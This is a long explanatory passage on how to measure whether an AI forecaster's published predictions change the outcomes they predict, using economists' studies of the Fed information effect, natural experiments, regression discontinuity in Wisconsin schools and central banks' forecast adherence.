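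The first reaction can even point away from the final outcome. Suppose a well-known investor announces that private equity funds, which buy companies outright, will earn poor returns. Shares in the firms that run these funds fall at once, so the forecast seems self-fulfilling. Investors then withdraw their money, and the funds can afford only the most promising companies. A few years later, their average return is higher than it would have been, and the forecast has helped make itself false. An AI's warning that a firm will default could work the same way if the fall in the firm's shares persuaded its owners to put in more money. The evaluator would see a sharp fall in the first half-hour, then find a year later that the firm had paid its debts.

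## Rule out that forecaster and public are responding to the same news

Suppose a bad jobs report comes out on a Friday. An AI raises its probability of a recession on Monday, and private economists raise theirs over the next two weeks. The economists may have been responding to the jobs report, only more slowly than the AI, even though the timing makes it look as if they followed the AI. Economists have argued for more than a decade about whether private forecasters follow the Fed in this way or whether both respond to the same news.

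### The Fed information effect

Nakamura and Steinsson (2013), in *High Frequency Identification of Monetary Non-Neutrality*, found that when the Fed surprised markets with higher interest rates, private forecasters raised their forecasts of economic growth, even though higher rates should slow the economy. Like Campbell and colleagues, who had seen a similar pattern in unemployment forecasts, they took this to mean that the Fed was revealing good news about the economy. Economists call this the Fed information effect. In Nakamura and Steinsson's model, about two-thirds of the response of inflation-adjusted interest rates to an announcement came from changed beliefs about how high a rate the economy could bear, and the rest from tighter policy.

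Nakamura and Steinsson measured the Fed's surprises over the usual 30 minutes, but the growth forecasts came from Blue Chip, a monthly survey of about 50 professional forecasting teams. They could therefore see only how the forecasts changed over a whole month. They acknowledged that this required a stronger assumption, that nothing else related to the Fed's surprise changed the forecasts that month.

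Bauer and Swanson (2023), in *An Alternative Explanation for the “Fed Information Effect”*, reproduced the result but challenged the assumption. Across 120 announcements between 1995 and 2014, each percentage point of surprise tightening was associated with a rise of 0.92 points in the growth forecast, an estimate 2.47 standard errors from zero. But the result depended heavily on eight months when the economy was clearly weakening (March 2001, September 2007, January 2008 and April 2008) or strengthening (May 1999, November 1999, June 2003 and January 2004). Forecasters could have learned this from the news without the Fed.

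The Fed and the forecasters had plenty of time to respond to the same news. Blue Chip surveys forecasters in the first few days of the month, and the Fed's announcement came on the 17th on average. In between, the government usually publishes its jobs report and figures for inflation and retail sales. Strong figures could lead the Fed to tighten by more than traders expected, and lead forecasters to raise their growth forecasts before the next survey, without either influencing the other.

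Bauer and Swanson tested this explanation with ten measures of economic news, such as surprises in the jobs figures and recent changes in share prices. These explained 40 per cent of the variation in revisions to growth forecasts and 20 per cent of that in the Fed's surprises. In a longer sample of 217 announcements from 1990 to 2019, adding these measures changed the slope from 0.33, which was not statistically significant, to −0.59, which was. Given the same news, forecasters tended to lower their growth forecasts after a surprise tightening, as standard theory predicts. One of the ten measures, an index of business activity, included some data from after the announcement, but the result held without it.

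Bauer and Swanson think old news could predict a surprise because traders had misread the Fed's rule, as described earlier, and underestimated how strongly the Fed would respond to news they had already seen. If the Fed was also becoming more responsive over time, traders could have kept making this mistake for years.

### What the forecasters said and how accurate they were

In July 2019 Bauer and Swanson asked the chief economists of all 52 firms in the Blue Chip panel how they responded to Fed announcements, and 36 replied. If the Fed set a higher interest rate than they expected, 18 would lower their growth forecast, 13 would leave it unchanged and five said it would depend. None would routinely raise it, although the information effect requires forecasters to do so. Of the 34 who answered a question about Fed officials' economic projections, 24 said they did not revise their own forecasts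 in response, and one wrote that they trusted their own outlook more than the Fed's.

Bauer and Swanson caution that overconfidence could have affected the answers, and people who sell forecasts may not like to admit that they learn from someone else's. A record of what forecasters did is better evidence. One firm in the panel, Macroeconomic Advisers, sends its clients a daily estimate of economic growth, and in records going back to 2002 it had never revised that estimate in response to a Fed announcement. The estimate covers only the current and next quarters, though, so the firm might have learned something about later ones.

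Bauer and Swanson also checked whether the Fed had better forecasts to reveal. They compared its staff's confidential forecasts from 1990 to 2013 with the Blue Chip average. The table gives the root-mean-square error, a measure of the typical miss, in percentage points for forecasts of the average over the current quarter and the next three.

| | Fed staff | Blue Chip |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 0.42 | 0.42 |
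| Economic growth | 1.64 | 1.60 |
| Inflation | 1.13 | 1.05 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The Fed's staff had a clear advantage only for inflation in the current quarter, with an error of 0.89 against 1.15.

Two equally accurate forecasters can still learn from each other. If their errors are independent and equally large, averaging their forecasts halves the mean squared error. Bauer and Swanson answer that the Fed already follows private forecasts closely, so anything it knew beyond them should have made its own forecasts better. This argument is good, but it assumes the Fed's staff combined private forecasts with their own information well.

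Market reactions also gave little support to the information effect. Share prices fell by about 8 per cent for each percentage point of surprise tightening at the ten announcements that contributed most to the original result, and by about 7 per cent at the others. If those ten had revealed especially good news, shares should have fallen less. Bauer and Swanson have another explanation for 20 March 2001, when shares fell although the Fed seemed to have cut rates by more than traders expected. They point out that many traders had hoped for a cut of 0.75 points and got 0.5. The usual measure recorded an easing only because disappointed traders then bet on more cuts later.

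### Replies from defenders of the information effect

In their 2025 paper, Jarociński and Karadi allowed for both explanations at once. They studied 686 Fed events between 1988 and 2024, including speeches and testimony to Congress as well as interest-rate announcements. Earlier public news explained about 19 per cent of the variation in surprises at the rate announcements but only about 6 per cent at the other events. Some of that 6 per cent was probably chance, since they used 17 predictors.

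Jarociński and Karadi then used share prices to separate surprises due to the Fed's response to old news from surprises that revealed new information about the economy. They still found an information effect. When the Fed revealed good news, output and prices rose for a while, whereas surprises due to its response to old news had little effect on either in monthly data. But when they used only the rate announcements, they could not reliably tell the two explanations apart. Bauer and Swanson had limited their conclusions to those announcements, so the two papers conflict less than they seem to.

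In *Interest Rate Surprises When the Fed Doesn't Speak*, Miranda-Agrippino and Williams (2026) measured how expected interest rates changed in the half-hour around the release of inflation figures and jobs reports, when traders could learn nothing directly about the Fed's behaviour. Old news predicted these changes in much the same way as it predicted surprises at Fed announcements. It should not have done so if it predicts surprises only because traders misjudge the Fed's rule. When they repeated the test at 2 p.m. on the same days, long after the morning release, they found no stable pattern. They concluded that new information about the economy causes the predictability, whether that information comes from government statisticians or the Fed.

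This is a problem for Bauer and Swanson's explanation, but it isn't direct evidence that the Fed reveals anything. Traders who are slow to digest old news could produce the same pattern around data releases. The relationship was also weak, with old news explaining less than 4 per cent of the changes around those releases, and some of its effects changed sign after 2020.

A Boston Fed working paper, *Interest Rate Surprises*, also uses days when the government releases economic data. It estimates how markets respond to economic news on those days, then uses that estimate to separate the Fed's surprises into information and policy components, and finds that the information component is prominent. The method works only if traders respond to economic news from the Fed as they would to the same news from official statistics.

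The information effect may also depend on how the central bank surprises forecasters. Ehrmann and Hubert (2026), in *The Overdelivery Premium*, studied 2,381 decisions in 14 economies. A bank overdelivers if it raises rates by 0.5 points when forecasters expected 0.25, and underdelivers if it cuts by 0.25 when they expected 0.5. Both decisions leave rates 0.25 points higher than expected, but forecasters reacted to them in opposite ways, and only their reaction to overdelivery fits the information effect. For each percentage point of surprise tightening through overdelivery, they raised their inflation forecasts for the next calendar year by 0.53 points and lowered their unemployment forecasts by 0.38. After underdelivery, they lowered their inflation forecasts by 0.27 points and raised their unemployment forecasts by 0.32.

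Shared news could explain part of this difference too. A central bank is most likely to raise rates by more than expected after strong news, and the estimates for the 14 economies adjust for the year but not for each month's news. When Ehrmann and Hubert added Bauer and Swanson's measures of news to American data, surprises as a whole showed no information effect. Overdelivery no longer changed unemployment forecasts, although some difference between overdelivery and underdelivery remained.

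We still don't know how much people learn about the economy from the Fed's announcements. Bauer and Swanson don't rule out a small effect, and Miranda-Agrippino and Williams accept that traders may sometimes learn about the Fed's rule. They also point out that the two explanations make largely the same predictions. But the original correlation was clearly weak evidence for an information effect, because public news alone could have produced it.

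### How shared news creates a false effect

The same mistake is easy to make with an AI forecaster. Suppose one unit of bad news about a bank raises an AI's forecast of failure by 0.10 and the true chance of failure by 0.08, and that nobody reads the forecast, so it has no influence. An evaluator who compares changes in the forecast with changes in the outcome will find a slope of 0.08/0.10 = 0.8. It will look as if each rise in the forecast increases the chance of failure by 80 per cent of that rise. Collecting more data will make the estimate more precise but won't correct this error.

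To see when the problem is worst, let N be the news, F the change in the forecast and Y the change in the outcome:

F = hN + v

Y = βF + gN + e

Here h and g are the effects of news on the forecast and the outcome, β is the true influence of the forecast, v is any movement in the forecast unrelated to the news, and e is everything else that affects the outcome. If N, v and e are unrelated to one another, the naive slope is

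β + gh Var(N) / [h² Var(N) + Var(v)]

In the example, h is 0.10 and g is 0.08. If the forecast moves only with the news, v is zero and the slope is β + 0.8. If news accounts for half the variance in the forecast, the slope is β + 0.4.

A regression that includes N removes this bias, but it has two requirements. First, v must vary, because if news completely determines the forecast, there are no cases in which the forecast differed while the news was the same. Second, v must be unrelated to e. If the AI sometimes detects trouble that the public has missed, v will predict failures even if nobody reads the forecast, and the regression will overestimate the forecast's influence.

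Measuring only some of the news isn't enough either. If the evaluator's data capture half the variance in N, the bias falls only from 0.4 to about 0.27.

### Four checks on an AI forecaster

The checks below adapt the economists' methods to AI forecasters. They are proposals, not established practice.

1. Control for news that came out before the forecast.
2. Run placebo windows, measuring the same reactions at times when the AI published nothing.
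3. Ask users whether and how they revised their beliefs.
4. Compare the published forecast with one from an unpublished copy of the AI that had the same information.

Bauer and Swanson had to guess which news mattered to the Fed and to private forecasters. An AI forecaster's software can log every article and price it retrieves, which gives the evaluator a much better starting point. The evaluator should also include older news, since some people respond to it late, and should choose the measures of news before looking at the outcomes. Otherwise the evaluator could keep adding measures until an unwelcome result disappeared. The regression should exclude news from after the forecast. If the forecast frightened a bank's lenders into withdrawing their money and newspapers reported the withdrawals, controlling for those reports would hide the influence the evaluator was looking for.

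The default example called for recording prices on days when the AI publishes nothing. Some of these placebo windows should fall just after news breaks, because prices at quiet times don't reveal how people react to news without the AI. Miranda-Agrippino and Williams found no pattern at 2 p.m. but did find one at the morning's data releases, so an evaluator who checked only quiet afternoons could have wrongly concluded that the pattern was peculiar to the Fed. Suppose a market's estimate of a bank's chance of failing rises by 6 points after bad news when the AI is silent, and by 7 points after similar news when it publishes a forecast. The forecast then accounts for about 1 point of the second rise. It also helps to check the hour before publication, because the forecast can't have caused any movement towards it that happened before anyone could have seen it.

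It is best to question users both before and after they see the forecast. Bauer and Swanson asked separately about the interest rate, the written statement and the Fed's projections. An evaluator could likewise ask whether a user responded to the AI's probability, its reasoning or an article it cited. An article the user had not seen before is public news, even if the AI pointed it out.

Users should also say why they revised. One economist on the Blue Chip panel might change some forecasts in response to the Fed's projections, but only if they seemed to signal future policy and a shock to markets, not because they were good projections. Similarly, a user who distrusts an AI's forecast might still revise because they expect other people to act on it. Since some users will deny that a machine influenced them, the evaluator should compare their answers with records of their trades or their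 own forecasts, where these exist.

To get the unpublished copy, the evaluator runs the same model again with the same instructions and documents, and keeps the answer secret. Both runs have the same news and capacity for insight, so any difference between their answers should be mostly chance. Suppose that on many questions one run gives 0.55 and the other 0.65. If the events happen 46 per cent of the time when 0.65 was published and 43 per cent when 0.55 was, then raising the published forecast by 0.10 raised the chance of the event by 0.03, so β is about 0.3. When the forecasts vary more widely, the evaluator can regress the outcome on both forecasts and subtract the copy's coefficient from the published forecast's. The shared news and insight contribute equally to both coefficients, so the difference is β.

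This works best if a random draw decides which answer to publish, as in the two-run experiment described earlier. If the AI has already published its forecast, an evaluator with an archived version of the model and its search results could rerun the model, provided it had no access to later news. But if the owner ran the model several times and published a favorite answer, that forecast would not be comparable with the rerun.

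The copy can score as well as the published forecast even when the forecaster has no foresight, so comparing their scores isn't enough. Forecaster B, the pure steerer described earlier, might give 0.9 in both runs. Publishing one answer would move the event's probability to 0.9, and the secret answer would then score just as well. Comparing the answers reveals influence only where they differ, so this check, like other tests that rely on small shifts, needs thousands of questions.

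### Does the forecaster know more than the market?

An evaluator can compare an AI forecaster with a prediction market much as Bauer and Swanson compared the Fed with private forecasters. On ForecastBench, half the questions come from forecasting platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus, and forecasters see the platform's price or crowd forecast from ten days before their answers are due. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous forum post, Dominus (2026) recalculated the results in August. Of 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market. None did reliably better after a correction for the number of tests, which is needed because a few of several hundred entries will look good by luck.

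Two entries, Cassi AI's system and the median superforecaster, came close. Each beat the market in a test without that correction (p = 0.004 and p = 0.017, respectively). Dominus argues that these two don't need the correction because other people had singled them out beforehand. That is reasonable, but they are still two promising results among 527. The test was also harder than it sounds, because it compared each entry with the market price on the day the forecasts were due, which was more accurate (Brier score 0.077) than the older price that forecasters saw (0.084).

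Copying the older price would have scored about 70.9 on the benchmark's index for market questions. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6, but about three-quarters of the leaderboard entries scored no better than copying the price. ForecastBench also ran its own set of models with and without the price. They typically scored 51.5 without it, barely above the 50 for always answering 0.5, and 68.1 with it, which is still lower than copying the price would have scored.

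A forecast may be close to the price because the AI and the traders read the same news, so closeness doesn't prove that the AI copied the price. A forecast that scores worse than the price may still contain new information, since the AI might have found real evidence but exaggerated its importance. A better test is to regress outcomes on the price and the forecast together, and see whether the forecast still helps to predict them. When Bauer and Swanson ran such a regression for unemployment, the Fed's forecast had a weight of 0.50 and the private one 0.48, but the standard errors were about 0.3, so the regression could not show which forecast was more informative.

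If the AI has an audience, this regression should use unpublished forecasts on questions where nothing similar was published. Otherwise the forecast may help predict the outcome only because the forecast helped cause it.

### Influence without an information advantage

Suppose an AI's forecasts contain no information about events beyond what the market price already reflects, yet a randomised test shows that publishing them changes outcomes. Traders who know the price and still follow the forecasts may be trusting the AI too much, or may expect others to follow it. The random bets on Manifold contained no information and still affected prices for weeks. Someone with power over the outcome may also be acting on the forecast.

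An AI that forecasts no better than the market may still have informed someone. A bank's depositors may never look at the price of insuring its debt, so an AI that only repeats what the price implies could tell them something new. If they withdraw their money, they are responding to real information, even though traders had it first. The comparison with the market also averages over many questions, so an AI that is no better overall may still have discovered something important about one bank.

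Even an AI that knows more than the market may have less influence than it seems to. Nakamura and Steinsson point out that much of what the Fed reveals would have come out anyway, so revealing it has an effect only because people learn it sooner. Suppose an AI discovers in March that a bank has losses, which the bank's accounts would have revealed in June. If depositors would have withdrawn their money in June and brought the bank down then, publishing the forecast in March changes the answer to "Will the bank fail by May?" but not to "Will the bank fail this year?"

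## Use natural experiments when forecasts cannot be withheld

An outside evaluator may have only logs of the information an AI received, its forecasts and the outcomes. Randomly withholding forecasts would give clearer evidence, but the AI's owner may refuse or may already have published them all. The evaluator then has to look for a natural experiment, in which an accident or a rule gave similar cases different forecasts.

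### When the forecast is a fixed function of its inputs

Suppose x measures a bank's losses on a scale from 0 to 1, and the AI always forecasts f = 0.5x. The logs show that a bank's chance of failure is 0.4x. The losses may account for all of that risk. But the formula 0.1x + 0.6f, in which the forecast accounts for most of the risk, fits the logs equally well, because 0.1x + 0.6 × 0.5x is also 0.4x. More logs won't distinguish between these explanations, since banks with the same losses always receive the same forecast.

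*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) proves that in general nobody can identify the effect of such a forecast from logs. In the paper's simulations with American census data, adding the forecast to a model's inputs made the model worse at predicting what would happen under a new forecaster. The paper also describes three conditions that can make the effect identifiable.

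One natural experiment comes from randomness in the forecast. Suppose several banks have x = 0.4, so the usual forecast is 0.2, but random variation gives some of them 0.15 and others 0.25. If the forecast has no influence, 16 per cent of each group will fail. If the chance of failure is 0.1x + 0.6f, 13 per cent of the first group and 19 per cent of the second will fail. Some developers add noise to predictions to protect privacy, and language models often answer the same question slightly differently each time. But the variation has to be truly random, or researchers could mistake the AI's insight for influence.

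The evaluator can also identify the effect if the forecast depends on the inputs in a more complicated way than the outcome does. Suppose the evaluator knows that losses, x, raise the chance of failure linearly, but the AI's forecast is 0.6x². If the chance of failure in the logs is 0.3x + 0.3x², the x² term must come from the forecast, and the forecast's influence is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues expect this condition to be common because modern models are so complex. But it is risky to assume this of a good forecaster, because developers train forecasters to copy the way outcomes depend on inputs. If large losses are disproportionately dangerous, the forecast will curve for that reason, and the evaluator will mistake the direct effect of the losses for the forecast's influence.

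Finally, the AI may publish a category instead of a number. Suppose it publishes "high risk" when x is above 0.5 and "low risk" otherwise. If the chance of failure rises smoothly to 30 per cent just below the cutoff and jumps to 36 per cent just above it, the "high risk" label has added 6 percentage points. To apply that figure to banks far from the cutoff, the evaluator must assume that the label adds the same amount to every bank's chance of failure.

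All three methods need a record of the forecasts, which Mendler-Dünner and colleagues say public datasets rarely include. The methods also assume that a forecast about one bank doesn't affect other banks, so their estimates could be badly wrong in a banking panic.

### Using a forecaster's earlier forecasts

A forecaster that updates its forecasts regularly may create useful variation without any randomness. Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Causal Inference out of Control*, model a platform that repeatedly responds to its users:

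x_t = f(x_{t−1}) + g(u_{t−1}) + ξ_t

u_t = h(x_t) + r(u_{t−1})

Here x_t is the users' behaviour at time t, u_t is the platform's action, ξ_t is an outside shock, and g is the influence the evaluator wants to measure. The platform's action depends partly on its previous action, so the platform may treat two users differently even if they behave identically today.

For an AI forecaster, x could be a measure of stress at a bank and u the published forecast. Suppose the AI calculates each week's forecast as 0.5x plus half of last week's forecast. Two banks both have x = 0.4 this week, but last week's forecasts were 0.2 and 0.6, so this week's are 0.3 and 0.5. If, over many such pairs, stress the following week averages 0.42 at the bank with the lower forecast and 0.46 at the other, a difference of 0.2 in the forecast has caused a difference of 0.04 in stress, so g is 0.2.

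Cheng and colleagues prove that this generally requires outside shocks in two consecutive periods. One shock gives the banks different histories, and the other lets banks with different histories reach the same condition. When all the relationships are linear, a single shock is enough if the evaluator has a longer record.

The method fails if the past affects the outcome directly. Depositors who remember last week's forecast of 0.6 may still be nervous, whatever this week's forecast is. The evaluator could limit comparisons to banks that share a longer history, but would soon run out of comparable cases. In the 2023 version of the paper, Cheng and colleagues showed this with American avocado sales, treating price as the action and demand as the behaviour. They could find a comparison for every case when they adjusted for one earlier period, but when they adjusted for nine, about 26 per cent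 of the data had no high-price comparison.

### Thresholds that trigger action

People often act on a forecast only when it crosses a cutoff. A school might tutor a pupil whose predicted chance of graduating is 0.749 but not one at 0.751, although the two pupils are almost identical. Comparing such cases is called a regression discontinuity design, and it has four steps:

1. Confirm that somebody fixed the cutoff before the AI made its forecasts, and that people acted on it.
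2. Keep only the cases near the cutoff and fit a line to the outcomes on each side.
3. Measure the gap between the two lines at the cutoff, which is the effect of crossing it.
4. Check that cases don't pile up on one side, and that the two groups are alike in other ways.

The design fails if somebody can push a forecast across the cutoff. A loan officer who wants to approve a loan might rerun the AI until its forecast of default was low enough. Forecasts could also pile up near the cutoff without any manipulation if the AI favours round numbers such as 0.10, which would make the check for manipulation harder to interpret.

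Perdomo, Britton and colleagues used this design to study Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (2023). The system estimated each pupil's chance of graduating from high school on time and labelled them low, moderate or high risk. The state advised schools to help the high-risk group first. The system added a margin of about 0.03 to each score and labelled the pupil high risk if the total was below 0.785, so a pupil who scored 0.75 was usually high risk and one who scored 0.76 was moderate.

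The full dataset covered about 215,000 pupils whom the system scored in eighth grade, when most were 13 or 14. Perdomo and colleagues estimated that labelling a pupil high-risk instead of moderate-risk raised the chance of graduating on time by 4.8 percentage points (95 per cent interval −2.0 to 11.6), and that labelling a pupil moderate-risk instead of low-risk raised it by 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1). Pupils didn't cluster on either side of the cutoffs, and those just above and just below had similar attendance and backgrounds.

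An increase of 4.8 points would be valuable, since it is about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But the study couldn't rule out an effect of zero, because only 1,888 pupils in districts that used the system were close enough to the high-risk cutoff. The true effect would have to be about 10 points for the study to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. When the researchers doubled the width of the band around the cutoff, the estimate fell to 2.4 points and was still not statistically significant.

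It is also unclear how schools responded to the label. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that the state neither told schools how to act on the scores nor systematically recorded the help pupils received. A small effect could therefore mean that the help didn't work or that few pupils got any.

The scores were much too pessimistic. White pupils with a score of about 0.35, for example, graduated about 80 per cent of the time. An effect of 5 points, or even 12, is far too small for the schools' help to explain this gap of 45 points. To explain it, the help would have to work much better for pupils far below the cutoff than for those near it. The regression discontinuity can't rule this out, because it measures only the effect of the label at the cutoff. It would also miss the response of a school that ignored the labels and used the exact scores.

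### Releasing the decision and the forecast on different days

The Bank of England used to publish its forecasts several days after its interest-rate decisions, so researchers could measure the reactions to each separately. The Bank decided on rates every month but published forecasts only once a quarter, so two in three decisions were not followed by a new forecast. The forecasts also assumed that rates would follow the path markets had expected before the meeting, so they did not simply restate the decision.

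In *State-Dependent Effects of Monetary Policy*, Hubert (2019) used data from October 2004 to July 2015, just before the Bank began releasing its rate decisions and forecasts together. Hubert measured the surprise in each decision and each forecast by that day's change in the one-year government bond yield, then tested whether the effect of the decision depended on the forecast. Without a new forecast, a typical surprise rise in rates increased expected inflation three years ahead by 2 basis points. If the forecast that followed pushed up the one-year yield by 10 basis points, the same surprise reduced expected inflation by 7 basis points.

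Investors may have taken a rate rise on its own as a sign of a strong economy, but as tighter policy once they had read the Bank's forecast. Martinez and Sinclair report that Hubert's later work similarly concluded that publishing forecasts weakens the information effect of decisions. But Hubert admits that the result is puzzling, because in a standard model, good economic news after a rate rise should reinforce the rise in expected inflation, not reverse it.

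The main threat to this design is other news between the two releases. Hubert adjusted for nine major types of economic data, decisions by the European Central Bank, and the Bank of England's announcement of forward guidance in August 2013, and got similar results. The answer may also depend on how long the evaluator waits. Hubert and Maule, also using British data, found that on the day of a rate decision markets treated it mainly as news about the economy, but over a month they treated it mainly as policy.

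An investment fund could create similar data by disclosing a trade on Monday and publishing the AI forecast behind it on Thursday. The evaluator could then separate the market's reaction to the trade from its reaction to the forecast. But the comparison would be unfair if the fund delayed only its most alarming forecasts.

### Changes in what a forecaster communicates

An evaluator can also compare the periods before and after a forecaster changes what it publishes. In *The Perceived Causes of Monetary Policy Surprises*, Acosta (2021) made this comparison for the Fed's introduction of forward guidance in August 2003. Before then, the Fed's statements mainly described the economy, and investors had to work out what this meant for future interest rates. Afterwards, the statements also gave direct guidance about rates.

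Acosta measured how each announcement changed expectations of economic output by counting how often newspaper articles from just before and just after it described output as rising or falling. Before the change in 2003, surprises in interest rates and revisions to expected output tended to move together, as they would if the Fed was mostly revealing news about the economy. Afterwards they were essentially uncorrelated, because surprises about policy had become more important.

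Because of this change, the comparison of variances described earlier can separate the two kinds of surprise. Each of the two periods gives two variances and a covariance, for a total of six numbers. The simplest version also has six unknowns: the size of each kind of surprise in each period, and two numbers that describe how the surprises affect interest rates and expected output. If those effects could also change between the periods, there would be eight unknowns and no unique answer.

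Acosta therefore has to assume that a surprise of a given kind had the same effects before and after 2003. With this assumption, information accounts for about 80 per cent of a widely used measure of the Fed's surprises, which is hard to reconcile with Bauer and Swanson's doubts about the information effect. The assumption could be wrong, because the Fed introduced forward guidance when rates were unusually low, and investors may have begun to interpret its economic news differently too.

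A similar opportunity would arise if an AI forecaster began to publish its reasoning as well as its probabilities. Such changes are most useful when they are caused by something unrelated to the forecasts' influence, such as a new disclosure law. If the owner started publishing more because the forecasts had begun to attract attention, their influence might have grown anyway.

### Outages, model updates and staggered access

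AI forecasters offer some natural experiments that central banks don't. The examples below of outages, updates and staggered access are hypothetical, except those from Wisconsin.

An outage can hide forecasts by accident. Suppose a forecaster's website fails for several days, but the software keeps making and logging forecasts. On normal days 60 per cent of the relevant traders see the forecast, compared with 10 per cent during an outage. Among events that the AI puts at about 0.7, 66 per cent happen after normal days and 64 per cent after outages. Showing the forecast to an extra 50 per cent of traders has therefore raised the chance of the event by 2 points. If the effect grows in proportion to the audience, showing it to all of them rather than none would raise the chance by 2/0.5 = 4 points. Assuming proportional growth would be unreasonable for a bank run, where a few frightened depositors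 can frighten the rest.

An outage can serve as what economists call an instrument if it changes who sees the forecast without otherwise affecting the outcome. Planned maintenance is a better instrument than a crash, because a crash may happen when a crisis sends too many people to the site, and the crisis can also affect the outcome. Outages are most useful for questions that resolve within hours or days. If the question is about next year, most users will read the forecast when the site returns.

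A model update changes the forecast while the facts stay the same. The evaluator runs the old and new versions on the same questions and documents and picks out the cases where they disagree. Suppose the old version gives certain firms a 0.10 chance of default and the new version gives them 0.20. Of these firms, 12 per cent default if the AI published its forecast in the month before the update, and 14 per cent if it did so in the month after. Among firms on which the versions agree, 12 per cent default in both months, so the extra 0.10 in the forecast has raised the chance of default by 0.02. Its influence is 0.02 divided by 0.10, or 0.2. Detecting this reliably would take about 8,600 firms in each of the four groups.

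As with any rerun, the new version must not have information about what happened to the earlier firms, so the evaluator should use only events from after both versions' training data ended.

Perdomo and colleagues used the Wisconsin system's yearly retraining in a related test. They trained one model to predict graduation from pupils' characteristics and another that also used the system's scores and labels. If the system's predictions influenced graduation, the second model should have been more accurate. The second model explained 18.4 per cent of the variation in graduation and the first explained 18.3 per cent, so the test found no evidence of influence. But they warn that the system's yearly versions may have been too similar for the test to work.

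Staggered access means different groups receive the forecasts at different times. Suppose a lender gives its northern branches an AI's default forecasts in January and its southern branches the same forecasts in July. Between January and June, the default rate falls from 10 to 9 per cent in the north and rises from 8 to 8.5 per cent in the south. The estimated effect of the forecasts is a reduction of 1.5 percentage points, assuming the two rates would otherwise have changed by the same amount. The evaluator can check whether they moved together in earlier years. The assumption would fail if the lender started with the north because it expected conditions there to improve.

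Comparing people who choose to use a forecast with people who don't would be much worse than using a natural experiment. In Wisconsin, about two-thirds of school districts logged on to see the scores each year, and districts with lower graduation rates tended to log on more often. A simple comparison would have made the system look harmful, even if it had no effect.

### When a model looks better and patients do worse

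In medicine, it is dangerous to skip these designs and only check that a model is still accurate after people start using it, as van Amsterdam and colleagues' radiotherapy example shows. Suppose a hospital has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. In the slow-growing group, 80 survive the year with or without radiotherapy. In the fast-growing group, 50 survive with it and 30 without it.

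At first everyone gets radiotherapy, and a model correctly predicts survival rates of 0.5 for patients with fast-growing tumors and 0.8 for the rest. The hospital then stops treating the patients with fast-growing tumors because their predicted survival is lower. Later, the developer retrains the model on the new results.

| | Everyone treated | Model guides treatment | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
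| Survivors out of 200 | 130 | 110 | 110 |
| Predicted survival, fast-growing tumours | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Actual survival, fast-growing tumours | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Discrimination | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Brier score | 0.205 | 0.205 | 0.185 |

Discrimination here is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a better prediction than a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. Discrimination improves when the hospital starts using the model, even though 20 more patients die. The Brier score doesn't change, because a forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 whether the patient lives or dies. Poor calibration is the only warning sign, and it disappears when the model is retrained. The retrained model also has better discrimination and a better Brier score than the original had when everyone was treated.

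If the model is accurate after deployment, the hospital can plan around its estimates of how many patients are likely to survive under the current treatment rule, but that accuracy can't show whether the rule is good for them. A loss of calibration is a reason to investigate, though it could also come from a change in the mix of patients. The new records can't show whether the rule is good either, because they include no patients with fast-growing tumours who received radiotherapy. The hospital would have to compare its current patients with these tumours to similar patients from before the rule changed, or to patients at a clinic that adopted the model later.

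A prediction can also determine which outcomes people record. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) points out that a diagnostic test can affect whether a patient gets a definitive examination such as a biopsy. If a test catches 60 of 100 cancers and only the patients it flags have biopsies, the records will show 60 cancers, all of them caught. An AI that forecasts fraud could likewise appear to catch every case if auditors investigated only the companies it named.

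## Check whether anyone acts to make the forecast come true

A forecast can come true because someone with power over the outcome acts to meet it. A carmaker that has told investors to expect 100,000 deliveries may offer discounts in the last week of the quarter to avoid falling short. This is forecast adherence, and unlike an Odyssean announcement, it doesn't require a promise. The best evidence on it comes from central banks that publish forecasts of their own interest rates.

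### Central banks that forecast their own decisions

A central bank that values its forecasting record may set interest rates closer to its earlier forecast than the economy warrants. *Announcements of Interest Rate Forecasts* (2016) tests for this in New Zealand and Norway, where central banks have published such forecasts the longest. Mirkov and Natvik found that past forecasts helped explain rate decisions even after they controlled for the usual economic influences.

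The 2013 version of the paper gives the details. In a simplified form of their model, the bank chooses its interest rate i to make this sum as small as possible:

(i − i*)² + φ(i − i₋₁)² + κ(i − p)²

Here i* is the rate that would suit the economy, i₋₁ is last quarter's rate, and p is the forecast of this quarter's rate that the bank published last quarter. The weight φ measures how much the bank wants to avoid sudden changes, and κ measures how much it wants to match its forecast. The best choice is

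i = (i* + φi₋₁ + κp) / (1 + φ + κ)

Suppose economic conditions warrant a rate of 4 per cent, last quarter's rate was 4.5 and the forecast was 5. If φ is 1 and the bank ignores its forecast, it sets a rate of 4.25 per cent. If φ and κ are both 1, it sets a rate of 4.5 per cent.

Nobody can observe i*, so Mirkov and Natvik estimated it with three different rules. They had 51 quarters of data for New Zealand, from 1999 to 2011, and 25 for Norway, from 2005 to 2011. To keep the forecast from being just a proxy for last quarter's rate, they used only the part of the forecast that last quarter's rate could not predict. The table shows their estimates of κ and how much each implies the interest rate rises when that part of the forecast is one percentage point higher.

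| Rule for i* | New Zealand: κ | Implied rise | Norway: κ | Implied rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bank's own simple rule | 1.55 | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.34 |
| Expected inflation and output | 2.51 | 0.29 | 0.80 | 0.26 |
| The same, plus the expected next rate | 1.15 | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.22 |

All six weights are positive, and four are significant at the 5 per cent level. In the third quarter of 2008, for example, the second rule implied a rate of 5.5 per cent for Norway, but the bank set 5.75 per cent, as it had forecast in June. Forecasts from two quarters earlier added nothing significant in five of the six versions, so any adherence seems to be short-lived.

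### Perhaps the old forecast was just a good one

A simple rule leaves out much of what officials consider, such as house prices and financial market conditions. If officials were worried about a housing boom in both March and June, the forecast they published in March and the rate they set in June would both be higher than the rule implies. The forecast would then seem to influence the decision even if everyone at the bank had forgotten it.

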